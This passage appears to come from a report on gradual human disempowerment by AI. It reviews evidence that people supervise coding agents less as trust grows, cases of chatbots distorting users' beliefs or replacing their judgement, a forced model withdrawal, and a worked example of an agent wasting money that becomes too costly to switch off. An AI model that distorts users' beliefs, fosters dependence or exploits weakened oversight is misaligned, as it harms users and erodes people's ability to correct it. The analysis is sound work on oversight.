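Researchers can already study whether people check AI systems less as the systems prove useful, which is one part of this mechanism. Drawing on research that included interviews with 14 specialists, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) report in *Signals in the Noise* that as an agent proves useful, operators read its output less critically, lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. A controlled experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who thought an AI was more accurate were more likely to let it decide. Knowing more about AI made no reliable difference.

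The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of that difference may arise because people who dislike trusting an agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

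Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does from when it receives a human message until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, although users can interrupt only the actions they notice.

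The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. Their length didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that people's habits and trust were changing as well as the models' abilities.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), so people were least involved where mistakes were probably hardest to spot. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see what its customers' staff reviewed later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about hospitals or ministries.

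Since that study, Anthropic has changed the default. In February, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace these requests by default for most subscribers, letting safe actions through and blocking risky ones. In October, it said it was extending this default to most of its Claude apps. A user who never opened the settings would therefore stop approving actions without having decided to. Anthropic says the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did in its tests, which is believable, because people get tired of clicking "approve". The change may well make each session safer while giving people a smaller role in it.

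Independent figures are scarcer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software analytics company Jellyfish Research, used records of Claude Code from the company's own customers. People were active for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of reduced supervision, because the paper defines a turn as the work between two human inputs, so a long turn has little human activity almost by definition. Some of the longest turns were also mostly waiting, including one of more than three hours in which an agent waited for an automated process to finish.

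Surveys suggest that programmers want to keep some decisions for themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the AI agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people make a similar distinction in everyday life, judging how much work an AI should do separately from who should make the important decisions.

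That distinction is harder to maintain when agents also do the checking. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers also hand over parts of supervision, especially review. Some read the code only after agents have reviewed it several times. This is sensible because people and agents catch different kinds of errors. Some developers also keep part of the work for themselves so that they still understand the code. A company that ended this practice to save time would lose the people best able to take over from the agents.

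### Users who hand over their judgement

People may also let a chatbot make personal decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

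Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076%, for example when the chatbot confirmed a user's theory that relatives and government agents were stalking them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development.

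Some users asked a chatbot dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its replies word for word. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Evidence that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may not tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally teach them to encourage dependence.

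The measurements are rough. The classifier was within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The study is also about harm to individuals, and a person who lets a chatbot write their messages hasn't given it an office or a budget. The findings would be more relevant to political power if the people asking what to do were ministers or generals. Even then, the model would gain only influence, and the official could stop asking it.

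### Taking a model away

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, already in public use, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

Users lost access to the two models for 19 days but could turn to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. A company whose software relied on one of the withdrawn models would have had to choose a substitute, test it and perhaps accept worse results on difficult tasks. Losing all the alternatives too would have been far more disruptive. Anthropic found in a 2026 report that people who used Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

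The withdrawal is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a model that runs on its supplier's computers. It is weaker evidence that people could manage without AI, because the obvious replacement for one model is another model. Competition between suppliers makes each model easier to replace, but it also lets a company change models many times without giving the work back to people.

Open-weight models are harder for a government to remove. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download them, change them and run the model on their own machines. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models that would take years to remove. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs' examples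 included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

The chairs were arguing for early action, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but there are clear reasons why replacing the models would take years. No supplier can switch off the copies, so each company would have to find and replace its own. A company that has trained a model further on its own data would have to repeat that training with another model. Some companies may not know that a product they bought contains such a model.

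A government may have the legal power to order a technology removed but lack the money or engineers to do it. A 2020 law, for example, required American telephone carriers that had received certain federal subsidies to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, but regulators later put the cost at nearly $5 billion, and Congress didn't provide for the rest until December 2024. Replacing software should be easier than replacing equipment on thousands of masts.

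The Chinese models Airbnb uses gain no authority themselves, because Airbnb can still switch off any copy it runs. It would be harder to get many companies to give up models that are cheap and work well.

### How revocation becomes too expensive

Sensible savings can add up to dependence. Suppose the hospitals' purchasing agent does all the ordering from its first day, and the group keeps its twelve human buyers as a fallback at $80,000 a year each. The agent works well, so the group lets two buyers go every year. If the group ever switches the agent off, each missing buyer will cost it $300,000 in emergency orders before a replacement has learned the job.

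The group then discovers that the agent favours an expensive supplier, which wastes $2 million a year. Switching the agent off would end the waste, but the group would have to pay for new buyers.

| When the group finds out | Missing buyers | One-off cost of switching off | Yearly gain after paying new buyers | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 2 | $600,000 | $1.84 million | About 4 months |
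| After six years | 12 | $3.6 million | $1.04 million | About 3 years 6 months |
| After six years, if it had kept four buyers | 8 | $2.4 million | $1.36 million | About 1 year 9 months |

After one year, almost any manager would switch the agent off for wasting $2 million a year. After six years, a manager with a tight budget might put up with the waste, although the group has the same legal rights and the agent has done nothing to protect itself. Nobody decided that the agent should be able to waste that much. Each dismissal saved $80,000 a year and added $300,000 to the cost of switching the agent off later, but only the saving appeared in the accounts.

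The group could also buy a different agent, which might solve the problem with the supplier within weeks, but the group would still have no buyers. Where no substitute is ready, as in a battle, even a short gap could do too much harm.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. An organisation can test whether it still has the means to replace the system. The hospitals could switch the agent off for one day every three months, have the remaining buyers place the orders by hand, and record what ran short. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole economies, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. A rise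 in either would be a warning, but the hospitals' drill would reveal more about whether people could take the work back.
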